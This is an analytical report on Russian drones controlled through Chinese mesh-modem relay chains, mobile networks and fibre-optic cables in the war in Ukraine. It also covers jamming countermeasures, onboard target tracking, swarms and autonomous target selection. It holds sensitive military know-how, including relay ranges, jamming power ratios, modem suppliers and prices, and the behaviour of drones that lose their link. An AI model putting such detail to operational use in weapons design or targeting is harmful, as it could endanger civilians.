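The first Shaheds needed no radio link. Crews loaded a route and target coordinates before launch, and the drone followed them using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, according to 24 Канал's *Ретранслятори для Шахедів* (2026). Most Gerans still fly this way, according to Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026), an investigation of the drones' antennas. Such a drone can hit a power station, but nobody can redirect it towards a moving train or call it off after launch.

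Modems that could provide a link first appeared on Gerbera drones. Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding them in 2024, and dev.ua writes that Russia tried the technology on these cheap drones for a year before fitting it to Shaheds. Ukrainians began finding the same modems on Shaheds in July 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable* describes one wreck from that September with a modem, several antennas and a forward-facing camera of the kind used in security systems. A pilot steers an FPV, or first-person-view, drone using live video from its camera.

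The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express concluded from the growing number of finds that Russia was fitting the equipment in series production. Analysts were less sure how the signal reached the drones. They thought that Russian agents might have to install relays on the ground, and that a chain of drones was feasible but complicated to operate.

Russia seems to have overcome much of that difficulty within months. In November 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) reported that relay chains were helping Russia hunt Ukrainian trains. The Starlink block then sped up the change, according to an analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. By late April 2026, the guided drones could reach Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro, Kryvyi Rih, Odesa and Mykolaiv, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as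 "Flash" who was then advising Ukraine's defence ministry, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* (2026).

### The chain from the border to the target

Moroziuk (2026) explains in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that the relay chain starts at ground stations near the front line or along Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus. Drones flying near a station pick up its signal and pass it to drones farther inside Ukraine. Commands travel inward along the chain and video travels back, so a distant operator can watch as a drone nears its target and correct the drone's course.

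Michael Bohnert, a defence researcher at RAND, regards the principle as old consumer technology, but says the difficulty is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

Delay makes it hard to steer a drone live through a chain of relays. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to return, a jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour travels about 56 metres in that time. An operator can allow for a steady delay, but this is harder when the delay changes each time the signal is rerouted.

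The link also has to carry pictures. Its speed is 2 to 50 megabytes a second, depending on distance and jamming, according to dev.ua. Makers usually quote radio speeds in megabits, so dev.ua may have meant megabits, which would make the real speeds an eighth of these. At 2 megabits a second, the operator would get a coarse picture, probably good enough to find a large building but not to tell one parked vehicle from another.

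### The strike on the Inkom business centre

On 29 September 2026, Russian forces released footage of a drone hitting the Inkom business centre in Kyiv. The drone was under control and transmitting video even though Ukraine had jammers throughout the city.

Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said a Geran-5 struck the building while a second jet-powered drone circled above it at nearly three kilometres. He said the second drone carried a mesh radio, relayed the Geran-5's signal, filmed the attack and transmitted the pictures immediately. He ruled out secret satellites, Russian agents and small drones launched from a larger one as explanations.

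Kyiv is about 90 km from Belarus at the nearest point. By the radio-horizon formula, a drone at 100 metres has a clear path to an antenna at a soldier's height only within about 47 km, so a drone diving on central Kyiv would lose contact with a station in Belarus before impact. A drone at 3,000 metres can stay in contact with Belarus and has an almost unobstructed line of sight to the streets below.

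The footage is good evidence of a working video link. Attack drones of this type do not normally return, so the drone must have sent the video by radio. The footage is weaker evidence that an operator was steering, because commands travel in the opposite direction from video, and a drone flying to preset coordinates could also film its own dive. A visible course correction late in the flight would be stronger evidence of steering than the hit itself.

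*Networking the Shahed*, by luftlage, notes that the Russian defence ministry has published a growing volume of footage of Geran-2 strikes. The ministry chooses what to release and has little reason to publish flights that lost contact and missed, so the number of videos of successful strikes provides almost no information about the failure rate.

If Beskrestnov is right, the network gave people more control over the drone and left less for the machine to decide. The IoBT's founders, who expected machines to take over much of the work, did not emphasise this possibility. An older Geran needs no operator after launch, but the operator of a networked one can choose a target, change it and steer the drone until impact. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the drones were now operating "essentially like FPV".

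That control did not make the attacks safer for people on the ground. The same article describes operators using the link to hunt civilian infrastructure in the capital. An operator who can see a building can avoid it, but can also target it more reliably than a drone that has only the building's coordinates.

### How far an operator can steer

The most widely quoted control range is 150 to 175 km from the nearest ground control point. The figure comes from a study by the Kyiv think tank KI Insights, released by the British publisher Calibre Defence. *Дрони стають мережею* (Herts, 2026) gives a shortened translation, and dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km* adds that the range was about half as long a year earlier.

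KI Insights collected data from Ukrainian websites that auction captured Russian equipment, an inventive way to track what Russia puts in its drones. A rise in the number of modems for sale would be strong evidence that Russia had fitted more of them. But the sample leaves out equipment that burned or exploded, and sellers may favour parts that attract buyers. Auction records also can't be used to measure a radio link's range, which requires other evidence, such as tracked flights. One case in the study is a demonstration of live control over Dnipro, about 100 km from the front.

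Militarnyi's *Chinese Company Xingkai Technology Exposed for Supplying Mesh Modems* (2026) gives a range of 100 to 300 km, but this is for a single link between two modems with a clear path between them. A chain of several such links could in principle reach well beyond 175 km. In practice, each extra link needs another drone in the right place and still flying, so the study's 175 km figure is better read as what Russia could usually manage in 2026 than as a physical limit. KI Insights expects the range to grow.

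Belarus matters partly because Kyiv is well within the reported range from Belarusian territory but beyond it from Russian territory, which is roughly 200 km away. Radio towers along the Belarusian border have guided drones to Kyiv and north-western Ukraine, according to Herts. In June 2026 Ukraine publicly identified four Russian relays in Belarus and demanded that they stop transmitting. 24 Канал reports that they did, but in September Ukraine's border service said Belarus was again helping Russia with relay equipment.

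These claims all come from the Ukrainian side, which wants to pressure Belarus. But claims about a fixed transmitter are easier to check than most wartime claims, because anyone with suitable receivers on Ukraine's side of the border can take bearings on it. Records of guided strikes on Kyiv before, during and after the summer shutdown would show how much the towers contribute.

### The suspected repeaters in Kyiv

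On 3 October Beskrestnov also suggested an explanation that did not depend on Belarus, that Russia might have hidden one to three mesh repeaters inside Kyiv. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia may be using hidden Mesh repeaters in Kyiv* (2026), his main reason was an earlier strike on a building of the SBU, Ukraine's security service. He had found no other Shahed in the air nearby that could have relayed the signal. Specialists had also examined the debris of downed drones and found no other communication equipment that would account for live control.

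He stressed that this was a hypothesis and might prove wrong. Two days later he showed two modems as examples of how small a repeater could be, one with an output of several watts and the other of several dozen. Neither modem had been found in Kyiv. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine expert shows Mesh repeaters used by Shahed drones* (2026), he said such a device could fit in a car or a suitcase.

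The SBU strike is weaker evidence of a relay network than it first appears. A relay does not have to be nearby if it flies high enough. A relay drone at 3,000 metres could have a clear line of sight to a drone at 100 metres more than 200 km away, although the signal might be too weak at that distance and buildings could block it during the final dive. The drone could also have hit the building without a relay by flying to preset coordinates.

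In his account of the Inkom strike, the relay was in the air and no Russian agents were involved, so that attack would not have needed hidden repeaters. Moroziuk published the account on 21 October without saying when it was given, so it is unclear whether the source had dropped the earlier idea or thought that Russia used different methods for different strikes. No hidden repeater has come to light.

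Ukraine can shoot down an airborne relay, and Russia then has to send another. A repeater in a flat would keep working through every raid until the police found it, and Beskrestnov warned that electronic warfare could not protect Kyiv in the meantime. Russia could get past Ukraine's electronic defences without better technology by recruiting someone with a spare room and an internet connection to host a repeater.

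### The modems and their maker

The strongest evidence about the equipment comes from an undercover purchase attempt described in *China's drone modem pipeline* (Zayakin and Ryan X, 2026), an investigation published in The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. Zayakin and Ryan X examined an unmarked modem, obtained privately in Ukraine, from an upgraded type of Gerbera first seen in summer 2026.

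An investigator from Nordsint then posed as a military supplier at Alabuga, the Russian site where workers assemble Gerans and Gerberas, and contacted the Chinese company Shenzhen Xingkai Technology. The investigators sent a photograph of the modem and asked for exactly the same version. The company's director and owner confirmed that Xingkai made it and was the only manufacturer. He sent a manual and, when they asked for proof, photographs and video from a warehouse. The device in the video matched the one from the Gerbera.

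Xingkai then issued an invoice of about $2.87 million for 500 modems, or $5,740 each. The buyers had openly said the modems were for military use, and according to Militarnyi, the company kept discussing the deal and proposed payment through three banks.

The invoice shows that the company was willing to sell to a buyer who claimed to represent a drone factory. It does not prove delivery, and the journalists never meant to complete the order. However, they also identified two firms that had shipped Xingkai products to Russia, with customs declarations that listed the products as antennas and remote-control devices. In an earlier investigation, The Insider had found an invoice for 30 modems bound for Vladivostok.

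The Insider also estimates that Xingkai accounts for about half of the high-power mesh modems in Gerans and Gerberas. This is much harder to check than the invoice, because a count from wreckage would miss modems destroyed in the explosion and a count from customs records would miss shipments with misleading descriptions. It seems safer to conclude only that Xingkai is a major supplier.

Identifying a modem from wreckage is difficult even for specialists. Militarnyi's *Mesh Network Device Found on Downed Russian Gerbera Drone* described one recovered device as an ordinary industrial router from the Chinese company Shenzhen Sinosun Technology. OSMP (2025), an online archive of munitions photographs, shows a module labeled as part of the same router series, but adds that Ukrainian military sources identified it as the XK-F358, a more capable mesh modem from Xingkai. Militarnyi's *Russians Supplied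 with Chinese Radio Modems for Geran-5 Kamikaze Drones* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence also found the F358 in the Geran-5. Zayakin and Ryan X say that some sources, including a Ukrainian intelligence website, confused the F358 with a similar model, the F-359.

These corrections do not affect the main finding, since all the candidates are radios and several wrecks also had cameras. They do matter for sanctions, because a government that names the wrong model or company may restrict the wrong product. A more basic limitation is that wreckage shows what a drone carried, but not whether the modem was working or how many hops its signal took.

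The supply chain may give Western governments some influence. BlackSeaNews' *Китайские компании помогают дронам РФ обходить ПВО и бомбить Украину* reports on an investigation that found the Chinese modem's main processor is a programmable chip from the American company AMD. Chinese firms reportedly buy such chips through intermediaries, so a US export ban would have to reach sellers several steps removed from AMD.

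### Weak points and Ukraine's responses

Cost is the most obvious limit. Herts puts the Chinese modems at $2,000 to $12,000, while the cheaper Starlink terminals suitable for drones cost a little over $400. At the invoice price, a modem costs about 14 times as much as one of these terminals. Euromaidan Press estimates that Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month. Fitting each one with a modem at that price would cost nearly $29 million a month, and the 500 modems on the invoice would be enough for three days of launches. The cost may be one reason why most Gerans still fly to preset coordinates.

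Euromaidan Press and dev.ua both report that the network survives the loss of 80% of its drones, but neither presents this figure as a test result. Whether the link survives depends on how many drones could act as the relay. If an attack needs one relay and each drone has a 20% chance of surviving, ten suitably positioned drones give about an 89% chance that at least one survives. With only two, the chance is 36%. The claim is therefore plausible for a large raid but doubtful for a thin chain of drones at the edge of the network's range.

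Shooting down drones therefore weakens the network as well as stopping individual attacks. In late September 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was intercepting about 70% of Russian drones in large raids, but only 57% of the jet-powered ones. If an attack needed two jet drones, an attacker and a relay, and each had an independent 43% chance of getting through, both would get through about 18% of the time. With five possible relays, the chance that the attacker and at least one relay got through would rise to about 40%. Kyiv residents have reported jet drones over the city almost constantly since late summer, which suggests that Russia seldom depends on a single relay there.

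Ukraine is also trying to intercept more of the jets. In early October it was testing five types of fast interceptor drone, and Zelensky expected production of one of them to reach about 400 by the end of the month.

Opinions differ on whether jamming can work. In autumn 2025, Beskrestnov thought electronic warfare could defeat the system, depending on how widely Russia adopted it. By July 2026, Ukrainian specialists were testing jammers built for the mesh channels of jet-powered Shaheds. KI Insights' study, published that October, found that Ukraine could not yet suppress the network reliably. Both assessments could be right if the network grew faster than Ukraine's ability to jam it.

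To protect one building, a jammer only has to drown out the commands at the drone approaching it. Euromaidan Press argues that a jammer has to disrupt every drone in the mesh, but that would be true only of an attempt to silence the whole network. Protecting the building is still difficult because the relay overhead may be closer to the attacking drone than the jammer is. If the relay is 3 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 6 km away, the jamming arrives only a quarter as strong as the commands. From 1 km away, it would arrive nine times as strong. A city would therefore need many jammers, or very powerful ones, and those would also interfere with its own communications.

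A drone that stops receiving commands near its target is still dangerous, because it may continue on its last course or return to preset coordinates. Jamming may cause it to hit the building next to the one the operator chose.

Beskrestnov also wants Ukraine to copy the idea. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech*, he calls for domestic modems that can control drones at 300 to 400 km, since Western ones are too expensive and China supplies Russia. SpaceX's speed caps that autumn seem to strengthen the case for such modems. But Ukraine would have to keep its own relays alive over Russian-held territory, and it launches fewer long-range drones at a time that could serve as relays.

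### Drones on public mobile networks

A cheaper way to control a drone at long range is to put a phone modem and SIM card in it and use the enemy's mobile network. The towers are already in place, and the drone's signal is one among millions. However, the network's owner can block the SIM card or switch off the service.

Ukrainian investigators have found phone modems and Ukrainian SIM cards in Shahed wreckage since the winter of 2023–24. Hvylya's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with mesh tech to beat Ukrainian EW* describes a shift from mobile networks to Chinese mesh systems, but in October 2026 24 Канал still listed commercial mobile networks among the links Russian drones used. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, reports that a Russian company has presented a drone that carries two smaller attack drones. The carrier drone can reportedly use radio, Starlink or mobile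 networks at up to 150 km.

Ukraine's best-known use of Russian networks was its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. By Ukraine's count, its agents hid 117 drones in lorries and launched them close to the bases. Distant operators reportedly steered them over Russian mobile networks. The attack needed no chain of relays because the lorries had already carried the drones across the border.

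Russia has responded to drone attacks by switching off mobile internet across whole towns and regions. Na Svyazi, a Russian volunteer group that tracks the shutdowns, counted 69 in May 2025 and more than 2,000 in July. Some were thousands of kilometres from the front. People could not pay by card, order a taxi, use online maps or receive drone warnings sent through messaging apps. Top10VPN, a company that reviews internet privacy services, estimated that the shutdowns cost Russia's economy about $12 billion in 2025. The estimate is rough because it is based on economic statistics and the length of the shutdowns, not on recorded losses.

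The benefit is even harder to measure, because officials do not publish how many drones the shutdowns have sent off course. A shutdown can cut off a drone that steers by mobile data, but it does not affect one that follows preset coordinates, as many of Ukraine's long-range drones do. Some Russians suspect that the authorities also value the shutdowns as a way to control information.

Russia has tried to limit the disruption in two ways. It keeps a list of approved websites and services working during shutdowns. Since October 2025 it has also blocked mobile data for 24 hours on SIM cards arriving from abroad, so that a drone cannot connect as soon as it crosses the border. This block is more precise than switching off a region, but it also affected Russians living near a border, whose phones sometimes connect to a foreign tower while they are at home.

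## Jamming and onboard autonomy observed in the war in Ukraine

Mesh relays and mobile networks keep a person in control of a distant drone, while onboard autonomy lets the drone finish its task after it loses contact with its operator. Many engineers and analysts argue that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. The war in Ukraine is the best available test of that argument, because both sides face heavy jamming and have had years to try other countermeasures.

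### Why jamming favours autonomy

A radio link to a drone is usually weakest near the target. If the target carries a jammer, the drone flies towards the jammer and away from its pilot. By the earlier formula, a drone 500 metres from a jammer and 10 km from a pilot's transmitter of equal power receives a jamming signal 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone dives.

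Satellite links can also drop out. Crews steer the Hornet strike drone through Starlink, and the signal can disappear in a sharp turn or a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment (cited in Babych, 2026, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*).

An invented example shows how much onboard tracking could help. Suppose 60% of drones get close enough for the pilot to see and mark a target, and the link then holds until impact half the time. A drone hits 80% of the time with a working link. If it can track the target by itself, it hits 70% of the time without one. The share of launched drones that hit is then

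without tracking: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

with tracking: 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 45%

Tracking nearly doubles the number of hits, but even perfect tracking could not raise the hit rate above 60%, because it cannot help drones lost on the way. An army could instead use a better control link. If a cable kept 70% of drones under control all the way to the target, 56% would hit (0.7 × 0.8) without any AI on board. Jamming makes autonomy more valuable, but an army's choice also depends on the price and range of the alternatives.

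### Other ways around a jammer

The simplest alternative is to change frequency. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, reports that FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Spreading a jammer's power over that whole range, instead of a band 50 megahertz wide, would cut the power in each channel to an eighteenth. Molloy found that neither side's jammers along the front covered the full range.

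Pilots also moved from analogue to digital video. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that anyone with a portable receiver could pick up an analogue drone's video and see where it was heading. Digital links with frequency hopping made this much harder.

Jammers have practical limits too. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an analyst from a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard said that many Russian jammers could cover almost the whole spectrum but could not run all day and night, because the troops using them were often short of power and people. The troops tended to switch a jammer on after noticing a drone, so a pilot who hit the target on the first approach might avoid the jamming. Some FPVs carried two or three receivers on different frequencies, so a jammer had to block all of them.

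A larger drone can also carry a small one most of the way. Molloy describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, carrying an FPV drone to a release point. Moroziuk describes mesh relays that Russia used to extend its radio links.

The most successful alternative may be a fibre-optic cable, a glass fibre about as thin as a hair that the drone unwinds and that carries commands and video as light. The drone has no radio link to jam and sends no radio signal that would reveal its position. Russia introduced these drones in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press. The cable also works when the drone is on the ground behind a wall, where radio contact would often fail. Zhorov (2026) reports in *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* that Ukrainian soldiers use these drones for ambushes.

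By September 2026, 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (StrategyPage, 2026) gave much lower shares in April, 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but did not explain how it counted. Both sources could be roughly right, since the Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces.

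A drone's fiber-optic cable can snag or break. Its weight also reduces the drone's payload and endurance, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. Longer cables are becoming available, though. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company is selling reels of that length in Russia. The sale does not show that a drone can carry such a reel 100 km with a useful load.

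Armies can also counter jamming by improving the receiver being jammed. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) credited better satellite navigation. This example involves bombs rather than drones, but it shows that an army can counter navigation jamming without giving a weapon onboard autonomy.

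### What the software does, and what a person decides

Writers use "AI drone" for machines that do very different things. A strike involves navigating to an area, detecting objects, proposing some as targets, tracking the chosen one and attacking it. Software can handle any of these stages while a person handles the rest.

A drone can navigate without satellite signals by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored satellite pictures. Babych reports that some Ukrainian drones do this on preset routes. A channel that monitors Russian attacks claims that the Geran-5 can also steer by images of the terrain, but Ukrainian officials had not confirmed this when Zoria (2026) reported it in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*. A person still chooses the destination for such drones, and fog or fresh snow can make the ground hard to match with the stored pictures.

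Detection software uses models like those in the laboratory tests and can propose the most likely targets to an operator. The operator can reject a bad proposal but may never see a real target that the model missed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that Ukraine used AI to recognise targets, track them and navigate, but that these systems did not usually find, select and attack a target entirely on their own.

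Terminal guidance, which tracks the target in the last stretch of flight, has spread the furthest. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software keeps the drone heading for it. According to Bondar, the Molniya's software follows a contrasting, moving shape without recognising what kind of object it is. If the operator marks an ambulance by mistake, the software will follow it. Russian developers announced serial production of another such drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025. It homes in on targets its operators have chosen, according to the Institute for the Study of War's report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

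With terminal guidance, the operator usually decides to strike when marking the target, and the drone may hit it several seconds later with no link to the operator. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every such decision, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. Its defence ministry has also described technology that automates up to 95% of intercepting an enemy drone, leaving the operator only to choose the target. That choice still determines whether the interceptor attacks an enemy drone or a friendly one.

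Outside observers often struggle to tell which stages a drone handles. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Zhluktenko said that operators of Ukrainian drones make the final choice of target. Both may be right, since an army can leave a capability unused. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* could not settle the matter because the Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, declined to discuss its piloting system and the Ukrainian army did not respond.

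### Losses and hit rates

Published figures on drone losses rarely separate jamming from other causes. A pilot whose screen goes blank often can't tell whether the cause was a jammer, a hill or a loose antenna. The National Guard analyst told Gosselin-Malo that his unit compares frequencies, altitudes and routes from many flights to find out why pilots lost control.

In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They linked these losses to Russian electronic warfare but did not say how many drones were lost to jamming. This is still the best-known loss figure, but it is a poor guide to losses today because by 2025 Ukraine was using over 200,000 drones a month on average, according to Molloy.

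In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds reported that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, later reported that his team hit its intended target on 43% of flights. The success rate was 20% to 30% of all requested missions, including those the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference.

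Bondar made the strongest claim for onboard guidance in a March 2025 CSIS report, writing that it raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) described the guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit, but it drew on her work, so the two accounts are not independent evidence.

| Period | Published figure | Who counted | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
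| 2023 | About 10,000 Ukrainian drones lost a month | Watling and Reynolds | How many fell to jamming, gunfire or accidents |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | 43% of flights hit the intended target | Jajcay, for one team | Missions turned down before launch |
| Early 2025 | 60–80% of FPVs failed to reach the target | Watling and Reynolds | The share of failures due to jamming |
| Early 2025 | Success rose from 10–20% to 70–80% with onboard guidance | CSIS | Whether pilots, targets and jamming were comparable |
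| 2026 | Frequency of hits doubled | National Guard commander | How much came from more drones, cables or software |

The CSIS figure would be surprising if it covered every launch. Tracking cannot help a drone that never reaches its target area, so at least 70% of drones would have had to get that far. That is possible if most losses to jamming happen near the target. The count may instead have begun when the pilot marked the target, which would make the gain look larger than it was over whole missions. Units may also have given the new drones to their best pilots.

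Breaking Defense reported that only about 0.5% of Ukraine's earlier drone purchases had AI guidance, and that the military hoped to raise this to 50% in 2025 and expected a twelve-fold increase in killing power. However, in a fleet of fixed size, giving half the drones three or four times the chance of a hit would produce only 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. The rest of the expected increase would have to come from other changes.

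The newest figures come from the National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, who wrote in November that the frequency of hits had doubled in 2026 and the frequency of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled (Pivnenko 2026, *Три хвилини на ціль*). But a force can hit more often by flying more drones, without becoming more accurate. The Guard also switched much of its fleet to cable control, so the increases are not evidence for autonomy.

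A pilot with the call sign Mex told reporters that he hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away and could not have reached it without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. His account is good evidence that terminal guidance can save a mission, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Swarms in combat

The company Swarmer makes Ukraine's best-documented swarm software. In a typical mission, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, one drone scouts a route to a Russian position and two others follow with explosives. A person marks the area to attack, and the software on the drones then determines which drone will strike and when.

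If one drone in a group fails or runs low on power, another can take over its role, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* explains that the operator can transmit as rarely as once a minute, which gives the enemy fewer signals to jam or locate. But at 60 kilometres an hour a drone travels a kilometre between messages, so an order to stop could arrive too late.

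Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that the software had cut the crew for a drone mission from nine people to three. DroneXL (2025) lists the three as a planner, an operator and a navigator. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. The saving would be much larger with the 25 drones that Ukrainian officers say they have tested, or the more than 100 the company wants to reach.

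Larger groups of drones also need more communication. In early missions, drones overloaded their network by exchanging too much data, as the theory of crowded channels predicts. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes combat use as routine but small in scale, and cites Swarmer as saying that humans approve the strikes. Much of this coverage relies on the same Wall Street Journal report, so there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests.

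Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations by September 2025, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported over 100,000 missions since April 2024. These numbers suggest that soldiers find the software useful, but they do not show how many missions succeeded or involved several drones cooperating.

Russia has announced more ambitious swarms, but Bondar found little sign of them in combat. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt proposed a large aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller drones, with an operator setting the plan and the targets. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had fielded it, and the Ukrainian soldiers she spoke to could not confirm any use. Because Russia often sends half-finished equipment into battle, this absence is stronger evidence that it lacks a usable system than it would be for a more cautious army.

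Russia's Lancet attack drone works within a network that people control. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, whose crew chooses the target and passes the coordinates and pictures to the Lancet. One operator said he could switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" on the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a Ukrainian boat thought the drone's movements looked more like a human pilot's.

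The simpler Molniya has spread much faster than the Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. A basic Molniya originally cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya now have some onboard tracking.

The V2U is the most autonomous Russian drone in Bondar's report. The ones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems that an operator could have used to control them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but they had a camera and a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, which strongly suggests that they could search for targets on their own.

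Observers have seen six or seven V2Us fly together. Bondar suggests that they may recognise one another by painted marks on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio. She calls this an inference. The marks could also help ground crews tell the drones apart, and several drones with the same software might behave alike without coordinating.

| System | Drones in a mission | Human role | Software's role |
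|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | Typically 3 in combat, up to 25 in tests | Three people plan, mark the area and approve strikes | Timing, order of attack and replacement of failed drones |
| Kronshtadt's swarm, Russia | Up to 10 small drones planned, none confirmed in combat | Operator sets the plan and targets | Flight and division of tasks |
| Lancet, Russia | One attack drone with a reconnaissance drone | Crew chooses the target | Final approach, to a disputed extent |
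| Molniya, Russia | One | Operator marks the target | Last stretch if the link fails |
| V2U, Russia | Six or seven seen together | No radio contact in late 2025 versions | Search, choice of target, attack and possibly formation flying |

There is better evidence of Ukrainian drones cooperating in combat than of Russian drones doing so, but the stronger reported case of a drone choosing its own target is Russian. Swarmer's drones handle much of their own coordination, but a person tells them where to attack.

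### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. It can return, wait, continue to a target that a person has chosen, or select a target itself, and each option carries a different military risk.

Returning to the launch point when jamming cuts the control link saves a drone but abandons its mission, so an enemy can stop the mission with a jammer alone. The returning drone may also lead the enemy to its crew. If it relies on satellite navigation, jamming or spoofing can prevent it from finding its way, and an armed drone that gets lost may come down among friendly troops.

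Waiting out the jamming makes sense if the interruption will be short, and it may be, since the National Guard analyst notes that jammers can't run constantly. But a drone that hovers or circles drains its battery and is easy to shoot down. If it lands intact, the enemy can study its software and keys.

A drone that loses its signal can still complete its mission by continuing to a target already chosen for it. According to Babych, drones that lost their signal during Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases followed programmed routes and hit their assigned targets. This method suits parked aircraft because they do not move.

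The danger grows with the time since a person last saw the scene. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 400 metres in about 14 seconds. If it loses contact 20 kilometres away, it flies without contact for 12 minutes, long enough for a truck to leave or a bus to arrive. Tracking software can also switch to the wrong object when smoke or another vehicle passes in front of the target.

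A drone that selects its own target can attack something its operators did not know was there, but it can also attack something they would have spared. Suppose it searches an area with five enemy vehicles and 95 others. If its detector finds 90% of the enemy vehicles and mistakes 5% of the others for them, it will identify 4.5 real targets and 4.75 false ones on average. Slightly more than half of the targets it identifies would be false, even though the detector's error rates seem low. The decoys and printed patterns from the laboratory experiments could increase that share.

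A drone could combine these options by returning if it loses contact before a person has marked a target and continuing if it loses contact afterwards. A person would still choose the target, but the drone would have to abandon the attack if jamming cut contact before that choice was made.

### Documented errors

Bondar describes a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target together. However, V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack. Observers on the ground could see the drones circle, but they would have needed other evidence, such as data from a wreck, to know the planned route.

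*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports more direct evidence from a later attack. Ukrainian investigators found an AI computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. Readable software can reveal what kinds of object a drone was looking for. But the drone may have worked as its makers intended, and to establish that it misidentified its target, investigators would also need to know what its camera saw and whether anyone had marked the target.

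On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser who had explained the mesh attacks on Kyiv, said Ukraine now jams both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital. He said in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that the drones that still get through rely on autonomous guidance and hit the city practically "at random". Attacks that day killed at least nine people, injured 49 and damaged the German embassy.

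Beskrestnov helps shape Ukraine's technical defences and has a reason to present the jamming as a success. Russia could also have aimed at some of the places it hit. If he is right, though, the jamming kept operators from aiming precisely but did not stop the attack. People in the city would have been safer from deliberate strikes on particular buildings but still at risk from drones that missed.

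None of these accounts documents an autonomous drone striking its own side. This is only weak evidence that no such strike has happened, because armies seldom publicise these accidents and an attack drone usually destroys much of the evidence when it explodes.

### How close full autonomy is

The case that full autonomy is close rests partly on how quickly tracking has spread. Axe, who covers drone warfare, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. He writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that its large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range FPVs and in 2026 on drones that strike well behind the front. Rozouvan reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes attacks on trucks, trains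 and ships up to 150 miles (about 240 km) from the front, which is farther than cables of the usual length can reach.

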